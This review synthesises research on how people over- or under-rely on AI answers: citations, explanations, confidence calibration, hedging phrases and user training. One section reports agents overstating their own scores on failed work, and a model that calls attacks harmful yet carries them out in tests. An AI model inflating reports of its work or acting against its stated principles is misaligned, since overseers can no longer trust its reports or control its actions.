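Source links are supposed to make checking quicker, so that it is worth the user's time more often. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that features have more reliable effects when they make checking easier. They rely particularly on a large 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which people followed fewer wrong answers from an LLM when the answers came with sources.

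It is less clear that people used the sources to check anything. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in that experiment clicked on at least one link only 22–28% of the time. The researchers had chosen links to accurate, high-quality pages. Warren and colleagues suspect that the benefit came partly from the credibility of the sources' names. If so, a link to a respectable website that doesn't support the answer could do harm, because users would take it as a sign of quality without opening it.

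Warren and colleagues showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with a model's verdict, its stated certainty and two documents. Participants could open the documents in the same window, without clicking through to another site. They then chose between using the verdict and doing more research. Sixty-four percent opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants named the documents as a basis for their decisions more often than any other kind of information.

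This is encouraging for products like the Los Angeles benefits chatbot, which shows direct citations. A caseworker is more likely to read the relevant sentence of the policy manual if it appears under the answer than if she has to follow a link and search a long page. But every group in the experiment had the documents, so the experiment didn't measure how much the documents reduced over-reliance. Participants still used 36% of the wrong verdicts and declined to use 27% of the right ones. They also had up to five minutes for each claim and no clients waiting.

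Reading a source is only useful if the reader can judge it. Warren and colleagues removed the sources' names, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was trustworthy. The provider's choice of passage also matters, because if the chatbot quotes the general rule on medical deductions and leaves out the sentence about age and disability, the caseworker can check the answer carefully and still get it wrong.

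### Explanations

Explanations give users the reasons for an answer, in the hope that they will notice bad ones. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations on their own made people follow both right and wrong answers more often and ask fewer follow-up questions. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, so they do sometimes notice bad reasons. But a fluent model can also produce consistent reasons for a wrong answer.

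Medical students seem to be vulnerable to misleading AI explanations. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 students. Misleading explanations significantly reduced their diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

Explanations can also lead users to check less of the evidence. In the study by Warren and colleagues, 83% of participants without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 57% when the model explained its verdict and 55% when it explained its uncertainty. Opening fewer documents did not significantly change how often participants used wrong verdicts, perhaps because many read at least one document and could compare it with the explanation. Some said they had spotted errors in the model's logic that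 way. Others found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory. For a claim that windmills never generate as much energy as it takes to build them, the explanation cited parts of the same document as reasons for both more and less certainty.

Even a clear explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (how coherent and understandable it seems to people) from its faithfulness to the model's actual decision process. A persuasive but unfaithful explanation gives users false confidence that they know why the model answered as it did. This matters less when the user only wants to know whether an answer is right. A caseworker who sees a client's income added up line by line can find a wrong figure whether or not the model calculated the total that way.

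That example also suggests that an explanation is worth showing when checking it takes less work than doing the task. Bo and colleagues describe earlier research in which users ignored explanations that took more effort to follow than the task itself. A caseworker can check four lines of addition more easily than work out an income from a folder of payslips. Three paragraphs on why a mole looks harmless don't save a patient any work, because she cannot check them.

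### Answering first

"Cognitive forcing" designs make users think before they can accept an answer. The interface might delay the AI's recommendation, hide it until users ask for it, or require their own answer first. In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such designs with people making nutrition decisions using AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. They found that the designs can reduce over-reliance.

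The later experiment by Bo and colleagues makes this finding look less attractive. They treat all three of their additions as forms of cognitive forcing. The implicit answer, which left participants to do the last step of the calculation themselves, demanded the most thought and had its worst effect in the jar task. Participants moved at least slightly towards 67% of the helpful suggestions, compared with 91% when they received plain advice. They did ignore more of the unhelpful suggestions, 43% instead of 15%, but relative to their first answer they took almost twice as long over the advice.

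Every group in that experiment answered first, as did all of Kıyak's students, so neither study can show how much answering first helps. But people behaved very differently afterwards in the two studies. With plain advice, Bo's participants gave up their first answer for a wrong one in 56% of the LSAT cases where the two conflicted, while Kıyak's students kept their diagnosis about 85% of the time. The two groups may have differed in how much they trusted their first answers. Bo's participants had got only 36% of the LSAT questions right on their own, when guessing would have given them 20%, so they had little reason to defend their choice.

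A radiologist has much better reasons to defend her initial reading. If she reads the scan before seeing the software's result, she will have already searched the whole image, so a false "no bleed" cannot cut her search short. Reading the scan first addresses the problem that eye-tracking revealed in breast screening, but she may then stick to a mistaken reading when the software is right.

The step also takes time. If the reviewer in the benefits office had to decide every claim before seeing the draft, this would probably take her at least as long as checking every draft. The office would lose much of what it gained by using AI.

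### A second opinion from other models

The reviewer could spend her time better if a signal showed which drafts need the most attention. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a signal on 72 physicians, all with training in AI. An earlier trial with flawed ChatGPT advice, described in NEJM Clinician, suggests that such training may not be enough protection by itself.

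Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had planted a clinically significant error in three of the six. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of ratings from three LLMs of different model families.

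Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The group shown the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is one of the better results for any addition to an interface, because the participants were professionals and the outcome was the quality of their reasoning. But the interval is wide and includes gains too small to justify much effort. The physicians also saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the gain can't be attributed to the traffic light alone. The gain is an average over sound and flawed recommendations, so reasoning about the sound ones could have become somewhat worse.

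A signal of this kind depends on the models making different mistakes. Suppose ChatGPT gives 100 wrong recommendations, and each of three other models independently fails to notice 20% of them. The light turns green if at least two of the three models approve. The probability that a wrong recommendation gets a green light is then

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

so about 10 of the 100 errors get through. Now suppose that 30 of the 100 come from a mistake that all the models share, for example because a treatment guideline changed recently and most of the text they learnt from recommends the old drug. All 30 get a green light, along with about 7 of the other 70. Adding two more models and again requiring a majority would reduce the total from 37 to about 34, but no number of models with the same gap could bring it below 30.

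A green light on these 30 may leave the physician worse off than no light. The signal works by directing her attention to doubtful cases, so she has less left for the rest. Agreement between several models also looks like strong confirmation, as it would between colleagues, even if they all learnt the same outdated rule from the same textbook.

The trial's errors were probably easier for the traffic light to catch than real ones, because the researchers wrote them into ChatGPT's recommendations. Similar models are more likely to share an error that ChatGPT makes by itself than one that a researcher invented. To find out how much this matters, a provider could collect real errors and count how many get a green light. It could also add a check that doesn't depend on a language model, such as comparing a recommended dose with the hospital's drug database.

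### Choosing for a given task

Friction on every answer becomes harder to justify as a system gets better. How much is justified also depends on how much harm comes from following wrong advice compared with rejecting right advice. The LSAT results give a rough illustration. Compared with plain advice, the implicit answer led participants to reject 19 more of every 100 pieces of wrong advice and to follow 8 fewer of every 100 pieces of right advice. If half of the advice that contradicts users is wrong, as in the experiment, they avoid 9.5 errors and lose 4 good answers in every 100 such cases. If only a tenth is wrong, they avoid 1.9 errors and lose 7.2 good answers. In that case, the design would be worthwhile only if following wrong advice did nearly four times as much harm as rejecting right advice, even before counting the extra time.

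A provider can avoid much of this burden by adding extra steps only where the system is known to be weak. The head-scan software could hide its result until the radiologist has finished her own reading if the scan has streaks, and show it at once otherwise. A request for a second look also makes more sense beside a "no bleed" result than beside a flagged bleed, because accepting a false "no bleed" can kill a patient, while doubting a correct one takes a few minutes.

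Most answers the caseworker gets are based on a written rule. The chatbot should show that rule next to the answer, including any condition about age or disability, so that she can compare it with her client's situation. An explanation would add little unless it set out a calculation. The reviewer in the benefits office has too many drafts to read a source for each, so she needs a way to pick out the drafts most likely to be wrong, such as a list of claim types with high error rates or a rating that the provider has tested on real errors.

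The person at home with a rash is the hardest to help this way. She can open a medical website but may be unable to tell whether her rash matches the description, and giving her own answer first would only record a guess. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes doesn't help her find them. The provider could help her more by having the chatbot list, in every answer about a rash, the signs that mean she should see a doctor whatever the diagnosis. She can check for a fever or spreading redness herself, without judging whether the diagnosis is right.

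## What the model tells users about its own limits

A chatbot can tell users about limits that affect its answer to their specific question. If someone asks about a rash, for example, it can go beyond the standard warning signs and say that it can't tell two conditions apart without a photo. Users see this while they are deciding what to do, even if they haven't read a manual.

A model's statements of uncertainty help a user only if the model makes them mostly when it is likely to be wrong. The user also has to interpret the wording as the provider intends. If "I'm fairly sure" means a 60% chance of being right to the provider and 95% to the user, the model will mislead the user even if its confidence estimates are perfectly accurate.

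### Confidence and accuracy

Suppose a provider asks a model 100 questions and has it state, with each answer, how likely the answer is to be right.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 51 | 85% |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 40% | 10 | 3 | 30% |

The model is well calibrated when it states 70% confidence, but ten percentage points too confident in the other two rows. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers, is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 7 points. Researchers call this average the expected calibration error.

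The table also shows how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If we draw one right and one wrong answer at random, the right one has the higher stated confidence 69% of the time, counting ties as half. Chance would again be 50%. Epic reported the same measure, called the "area under the curve", for its sepsis tool.

Poor calibration is the easier problem to fix. A provider with this table can display "85%" whenever the model outputs "95%", but that correction doesn't identify which nine of the 60 answers in the first row are wrong.

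Current models differ a lot in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy and in how much it varies between answers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Nearly all its confidence scores were between 90 and 100, so they were little help in deciding which answers to check. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of scores. Its confidence nearly matched its accuracy on the standard version of the test, but it was mildly overconfident on a version with buried evidence.

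Admitting ignorance is also a separate skill from having knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* reports results from a test of factual recall that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model, at 79%, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

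### Predicting success before and after a task

People often want to know whether a model can do a task before they assign it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from three families to estimate their chances of solving 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from the ones they wouldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at making this distinction, except in the Claude family.

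The researchers then offered models a series of nine contracts. A solved task earned a dollar and a failed one lost a dollar, and each model could solve about half of the tasks. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of their chances, but those estimates were too high. Some models learnt from their failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 came to accept only about half of the contracts and made a profit. It had become more cautious in general, much as users do after a blunt warning, but no better at telling which tasks it could do.

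Models do not necessarily judge their work better after finishing it. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 software repair tasks. A fresh copy of the same model then inspected each repair and estimated the chance that it worked.

| Model | Average estimate | Repairs that worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
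| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates barely separated good repairs from bad ones, with areas under the curve between 0.51 and 0.58. For all three models, estimates from copies that had seen only the task were slightly better. The differences could be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suspect that seeing a plausible-looking repair makes the model more confident, as it might a hurried human reviewer.

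Asking a copy of the model to look for bugs improved its estimates of whether a repair would work. One repair, for example, was supposed to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier. Without the instruction to look for bugs, the copy gave the repair an 85% chance of working. When given the instruction, the copy found that a later step would still leave the identifier out and lowered the chance to 25%, and the repair did fail. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad repairs about equally, so a provider could have got the same benefit by adjusting the numbers afterwards.

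These models are now several generations old, and a more recent result is more encouraging. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, then assigned each a probability of success. It attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. Its probabilities had an area under the curve of 0.71, which is decent given that no one had solved these problems and the model had already picked all of them as promising. But in nearly three of ten pairs of a success and a failure, the model would still have ranked the failure higher.

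### Rewarding honest doubt

Part of the overconfidence comes from how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward for good answers. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes this incentive to guess as a key limitation of the usual method. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the factual recall test, adds that most benchmarks also reward guessing.

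The remedy is to reward the stated confidence as well as the answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) does this with a "proper scoring rule", a formula under which a model scores best by stating its true chance of being right. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) arrives at a simple version:

$$R = v - (p - v)^2$$

Here *v* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *p* is the stated confidence. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 100%, it scores 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of 0.20. If it states 60%, it scores 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.36, which is the highest average any stated confidence can give. In general, a model with a chance *q* of being right averages *q*² by stating *q*, so becoming more accurate still raises its average score.

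Models tend to start out stating the same few high confidence scores, which gives calibration training little variety to work with. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) first teaches models to use a wider range of scores, and reports better calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks.

It is less clear what models learn from such training. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). Afterwards the correlation was 0.73, even though the test questions came from different categories than the training questions. This comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because the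 researchers measured confidence after training from the models' internal activations instead of their words.

On questions similar to the training material, the trained confidence tracked accuracy. On less similar questions, it tracked consistency, meaning how strongly the model favoured one answer over the others. Accuracy and consistency usually go together, but not when a model reliably picks the same wrong answer. On many four-option medical questions, one model chose the wrong option almost every time, yet its trained confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing. Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may not be detectable from within the model, because its false beliefs can be as strong as its true ones.

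If that also holds for larger models that reason before they answer, it is a problem for the SNAP caseworker. Suppose most of a chatbot's training text gives an age limit that has since changed. The chatbot will state the old limit every time, with no sign of doubt. Testing the chatbot against the current policy manual will reveal this error, but training it to be modest won't. A provider with a narrow product can therefore put its own test results into the chatbot's instructions. If the provider found errors on questions involving age, the chatbot can then warn users about those questions, even when the model shows no uncertainty.

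### What users take from the words

Some of what a model can detect about its own errors never reaches the user. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's internal confidence, taken from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, with people's estimates of how likely its answers were to be right. Participants saw only the question and the model's answer with an explanation. Across all the experiments, 301 people took part, with 40 questions each.

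The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with areas under the curve of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations did worse, at 0.59 to 0.60, and they overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were not reliably better at judging the answers.

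Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanation and the confidence expressed in it. Participants believed long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". But longer explanations did not help them judge which answers were right. The area under the curve was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements, and the difference was not reliable. A provider that trains its model to give fuller answers may make users more confident without making them better informed. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly warn that users mistake polished style for reliability.

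Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the mismatch between a model's internal confidence and its wording. One is that companies train models on human preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed answers. The other is that once a model has committed to an answer, it may produce whatever text best fits that answer. Their experiments tested neither explanation.

Users respond to expressions of doubt, but these are of limited use to someone who has no other way to find the answer. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants became better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because they mostly lacked the knowledge to find a better answer and were not searching for one. Across all the multiple-choice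 experiments, when participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time.

The models in that work, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are old, so the size of the gap may have changed. People's reading of ordinary phrases has probably changed less. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer when it came with different openings:

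| Opening | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People relied less on answers phrased with "I'm pretty sure" than on answers phrased with "I would answer", which expresses no particular confidence. A provider that used "I'm pretty sure" for answers with a 90% chance of being right would therefore make users doubt many correct answers. Providers have to test their phrases on users to know what they convey.

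### "I'm not sure, but"

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of such phrases. In September 2023, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Most also saw answers based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot, and half of these answers were wrong. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but".

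| Group | All questions | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

The figures are the shares of answers that participants got right. First-person hedges raised overall accuracy significantly, while the smaller gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. First-person hedges also raised *d′*, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, from about 0.8 to about 1.2, so participants did not merely become more sceptical.

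That is surprising, because the researchers had placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue whether an answer was wrong. The hedges seem to have worked by getting people to check. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Hedges that matched the model's errors might help more, since they would lead people to check the answers that were wrong.

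Even so, people whose AI hedged did much worse on the questions it got wrong than people with no AI. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system in future, and one participant called it "very non-committal". A company that wants people to keep using its product may therefore be reluctant to let the model express uncertainty often. The drop in willingness would presumably be smaller for a system that was right more than half the time and so had less need to hedge.

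A later experiment found less support for confidence scores. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people similar medical questions. Showing GPT-4o-mini's own uncertainty estimate as a single number beside the answer made participants less confident in their own answers but did not reliably improve their accuracy. Marking doubtful words or reasoning steps didn't reliably improve accuracy either. The researchers deliberately kept the model's flawed estimates, which can express high confidence in wrong answers, so the experiment is a fair test of how such estimates affect users but not of whether better ones would help.

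A more specific admission may be more useful than either a phrase or a number. The cues that Blanchard and colleagues list as having changed users' behaviour include explicit statements that no source data exist. They doubt that an organisation's chatbot would produce such a statement on its own, but the provider of a benefits chatbot could require one whenever a search of the policy manual finds nothing relevant. A caseworker who reads "I found no rule on this in the manual" also knows what to do next, unlike one who reads "I'm not sure".

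### Rules for candour, and how candour fails

Some providers publish rules for how their models should behave. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be "calibrated and transparent about its own confidence and reasoning". OpenAI's Model Spec ranks possible responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking sensibly treats needless hedging as a fault, though a smaller one than confident error. Both documents describe goals, and the evidence on overconfidence shows that models do not always meet them.

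A model can fail by hedging everything. A caseworker might get 100 answers from a chatbot, 15 of them wrong, and have time to check 20. If all 100 carry a caveat, she has to choose at random and will find three errors on average. If the chatbot hedges only 20 answers, and nine of those are wrong, she can check those 20 and find nine errors. Caveats on every answer help her no more than having none, and she learns to skip the ones that matter. Some users also suspect the motive for hedging. One participant in the experiment by Kim and colleagues thought the system hedged "to absolve it of responsibility" if it was wrong.

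The opposite failure is when a model confidently claims to have done something that it has not done, or not done well. This matters more as people give models long tasks and read only the final report. In *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their own scores on a programming benchmark by 20 percentage points on average, and gave themselves high scores even for failed tasks. In a variant that asked for the score in a separate turn, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes gave itself a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 mostly underestimated its score, typically by more than ten points, so a manager who had learnt to discount GPT-5.6 Sol's reports would be wrong to discount Claude Opus 5's too.

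Models can still overestimate their success after seeing the work go wrong. On one task in that benchmark, both of these newer models recognised that things had gone badly, but guessed scores of around 70% when the real ones were 7% and 14.5%. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models as embodied agents, which act through a body such as a robot's. Late in the tasks, average confidence exceeded accuracy in all eight. Seven had become less confident during the tasks, but their accuracy had fallen further. Users should therefore check an agent's claim that a task is complete, and providers can help by attaching evidence, such as test results or a list of the files that the agent changed.

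A model's description of its own conduct can also be unreliable. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model often said, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful, yet carried out such attacks in the test. Users who ask a chatbot whether it would ever invent a source or delete a file without permission are relying on the same kind of statement. The provider can check how reliable these assurances are by comparing the model's answers with records of what it did when it had the opportunity.

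## Training users

Manuals, on-screen warnings and a model's own hedges help a user only if she sees them while she is working. Training is supposed to make her less dependent on them. A trained caseworker might notice that a chatbot's answer about medical deductions ignores the client's age, even if the answer sounds certain and she hasn't checked the manual.

Training can mean four minutes of reading, a 20-hour course or an afternoon with a simulator that sometimes fails. Article 4 of the AI Act largely lets organisations choose. These methods have had quite different effects on behaviour, and at least one may have made people's decisions worse.

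### A few minutes of reading

The cheapest way to train users is to give them a short text. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested one on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Nineteen spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading an explanation of how ChatGPT predicts the next piece of text, its limits and risks, and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. The other 17 read only a general introduction. All the students then got eight maths puzzles, each with a solution by GPT-4o, and decided whether to use it. Four of the solutions were wrong.

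| | Introduction only | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice (over-reliance) | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected right advice (under-reliance) | 19.1% | 36.8% |

Only the rise in under-reliance was statistically significant. Half of the advice was wrong, and students who had read the full text correctly decided whether to follow it 57.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the other students.

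Most workplaces would soon stop using a system that was wrong half the time. If the rates in the table held for a system that was wrong 5% of the time, users would make the right decision 79.0% of the time without the full text (0.05 × 44.1% + 0.95 × 80.9%) and 62.6% of the time with it. The text would then be worthwhile only if following wrong advice did about 47 times as much harm as rejecting right advice. The rates probably wouldn't hold exactly, since people who see fewer mistakes may become less suspicious.

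The sample was also very small. The finding on under-reliance rests on 28 rejections of right advice out of 76, compared with 13 out of 68. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published averages puts the increase between 2 and 33 percentage points. For over-reliance, the interval runs from a drop of 27 points to a rise of 13, so the text may have reduced over-reliance substantially without the experiment being large enough to detect it. This might explain the result that puzzled Puppart and Aru, who reasoned that a general aversion to ChatGPT should have reduced over-reliance as well.

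The text probably didn't help more because students who know that ChatGPT makes reasoning errors still have to find them, and these puzzles were hard. When students rejected a wrong solution, they went on to choose the right answer in only 22 of 69 cases, not much better than guessing among the four remaining options. Thinking for longer didn't clearly help either. Students who took longer over wrong solutions accepted fewer of them, but those who took longer over right solutions rejected more of them.

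Other short texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru describe a 2021 experiment in which Chiang and Yin warned people that an AI performs worse on data unlike its training data. The warning reduced over-reliance, perhaps because it gave people a condition to look out for. In an experiment by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Puppart and Aru point out that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT.

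A brief lesson can also help people decide whether to ask a chatbot at all, which is a simpler decision than whether to believe its answer. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT* reports a randomised trial whose analysis covered 592 Australian adults who had no university education and had recently used ChatGPT. Some watched an animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, some saw the material as images, and a control group saw neither. Participants then rated, on a five-point scale, how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various questions. For questions that would normally need a clinician's judgement, the average rating was 2.42 after the animation, 2.69 after the images and 3.12 in the control group. The lessons made no difference for lower-risk questions.

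This pattern is more useful than the one among the Estonian students. Participants trusted ChatGPT less after the lessons, but the riskier questions were the only ones they became more reluctant to ask it. Someone at home with a rash could easily watch an animation like this inside the app, even with no employer to send her on a course. However, the trial measured intentions, and people don't always do what they intend, especially at night when no doctor is available. Whether they are safer not asking depends on how good the chatbot is and what they would do instead.

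### Distrust gets more expensive

Training that only makes people wary does more damage as systems improve. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, which asks for information and orders tests in simulated cases before it settles on a diagnosis. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

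Suppose physicians use such a system on 100 of the difficult cases. A course has taught them to be suspicious of its recommendations but not which ones to suspect, so they reject 20 at random and rely on their own diagnoses instead. They get about 66 right among the 80 cases where they follow the system and about 7 among the other 20, for a total of about 74. Following every recommendation would have given them 83. With an older system that was right half the time, the same habit would have reduced the total only from 50 to 47. The same course would therefore cause three times as many extra wrong diagnoses with the newer system.

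If the physicians could instead reject all 17 wrong recommendations and no others, and did as well on those cases as on the average one, they would get 89 diagnoses right. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the cases the system gets wrong may well be harder than average for physicians too. With a system this accurate, physicians could therefore gain at most about six correct diagnoses by spotting every error, but could lose nine by rejecting a fifth of its advice at random.

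The benchmark does not reproduce hospital conditions. Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians rather than teams of specialists, and the simulation did not measure patient outcomes. Real physicians also don't reject advice at random, although the pooled figures from Berger and colleagues suggest that people are not much better than chance at choosing which AI advice to reject.

### Twenty hours of training

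If four minutes of training is too little, a longer course might teach people to judge outputs and not just doubt them. The most relevant evidence comes from two randomised trials in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues, and both are easy to misread.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

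Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received correct ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the second. These figures are averages over all six cases, only three of which contained an error. If the correct recommendations helped both groups equally, the adjusted difference in reasoning scores on those three cases was about 28 points.

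Twenty hours of training was not enough to protect these physicians. But every participant had taken the course, so the trial does not show that the training had no effect. Untrained physicians given the same flawed advice might have scored 73% or 55%. The trial also had no group without AI, so it does not show whether the physicians would have done better without the flawed recommendations.

The group's earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, doesn't show whether training helps, because all of the physicians had taken the course before the researchers randomised access to the model. Physicians who could use the model scored 71.4% and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%, an adjusted gain of 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). That gain measures the effect of the model on trained physicians,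 not the effect of the course. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the result underscored "the critical need for AI education", and LUMS, the Pakistani university where Qazi works, likewise presents training in evaluating AI output as essential. They may be right that training is needed.

A comparison with other trials offers some indirect support for training users. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the American trial in which access to GPT-4 barely raised physicians' scores. Those 50 physicians had not taken a course like the one in Pakistan, but they also had less room to improve, because their unaided scores were much higher. Still, GPT-4 alone outscored the unaided group by 16 points, and the physicians with access gained only 2. In Pakistan, the gap was 39 points, and the physicians who used the model gained 27.5.

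By this measure, the trained physicians gained about 70% of the model's potential benefit and the American physicians about 13%. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* draws on similar comparisons to suggest that LLM support may bring larger benefits when combined with AI-literacy training. But the trials also differed in the model, the cases and the year, and physicians who struggle with a case have more reason to accept help than physicians who think they have solved it. The same course could have encouraged physicians in both Pakistani trials to follow advice more readily, which would have raised scores in the earlier trial, where nobody planted any errors, and lowered them in the later one.

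To settle this, researchers would have to randomise the course as well. They could assign physicians to training or no training, give everyone the same mixture of right and wrong recommendations, and compare how often each group follows each kind. The trial would need more than 44 people, but it need not be more complicated than the ones Qazi and colleagues have already run.

### Knowing how an LLM works

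Courses on AI tend to begin by explaining how LLMs produce text. Understanding this seems likely to make people harder to fool, but it is not obvious that they need it, since most people drive safely without knowing how an engine works.

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested an unusually thorough explanation, a game in which participants played the part of an LLM in training. They predicted the next word in a text, imitated model answers and chose the response that would earn a higher reward, while a score showed how well they were learning. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. All 274 participants then talked to a chatbot that tried to get them to donate to a charity, hand over money for no particular reason or choose a featured hotel. The odds that the chatbot succeeded were 42% lower among people who had played the game than in the control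 group (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.96).

Reported trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, so the game must have done something besides lowering trust. But the game also included examples of manipulation and emotional appeals, which may have helped more than the explanation of how models learn. The study also counted a donation to Save the Children as a success for the chatbot, so resisting persuasion was not the same as judging well. Among those who paid, people who had played the game gave more on average to the charity ($72 compared with $63) and less to the chatbot that had no cause ($43 compared with $61). That would be the right distinction to make, but these averages come from a subset of a subset of participants.

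Technical knowledge might even make people overconfident. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025), 246 people answered 20 LSAT questions with the help of ChatGPT-4o. On average, they got 13 right and thought they had got 16.5 right. Participants who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more, but didn't score higher.

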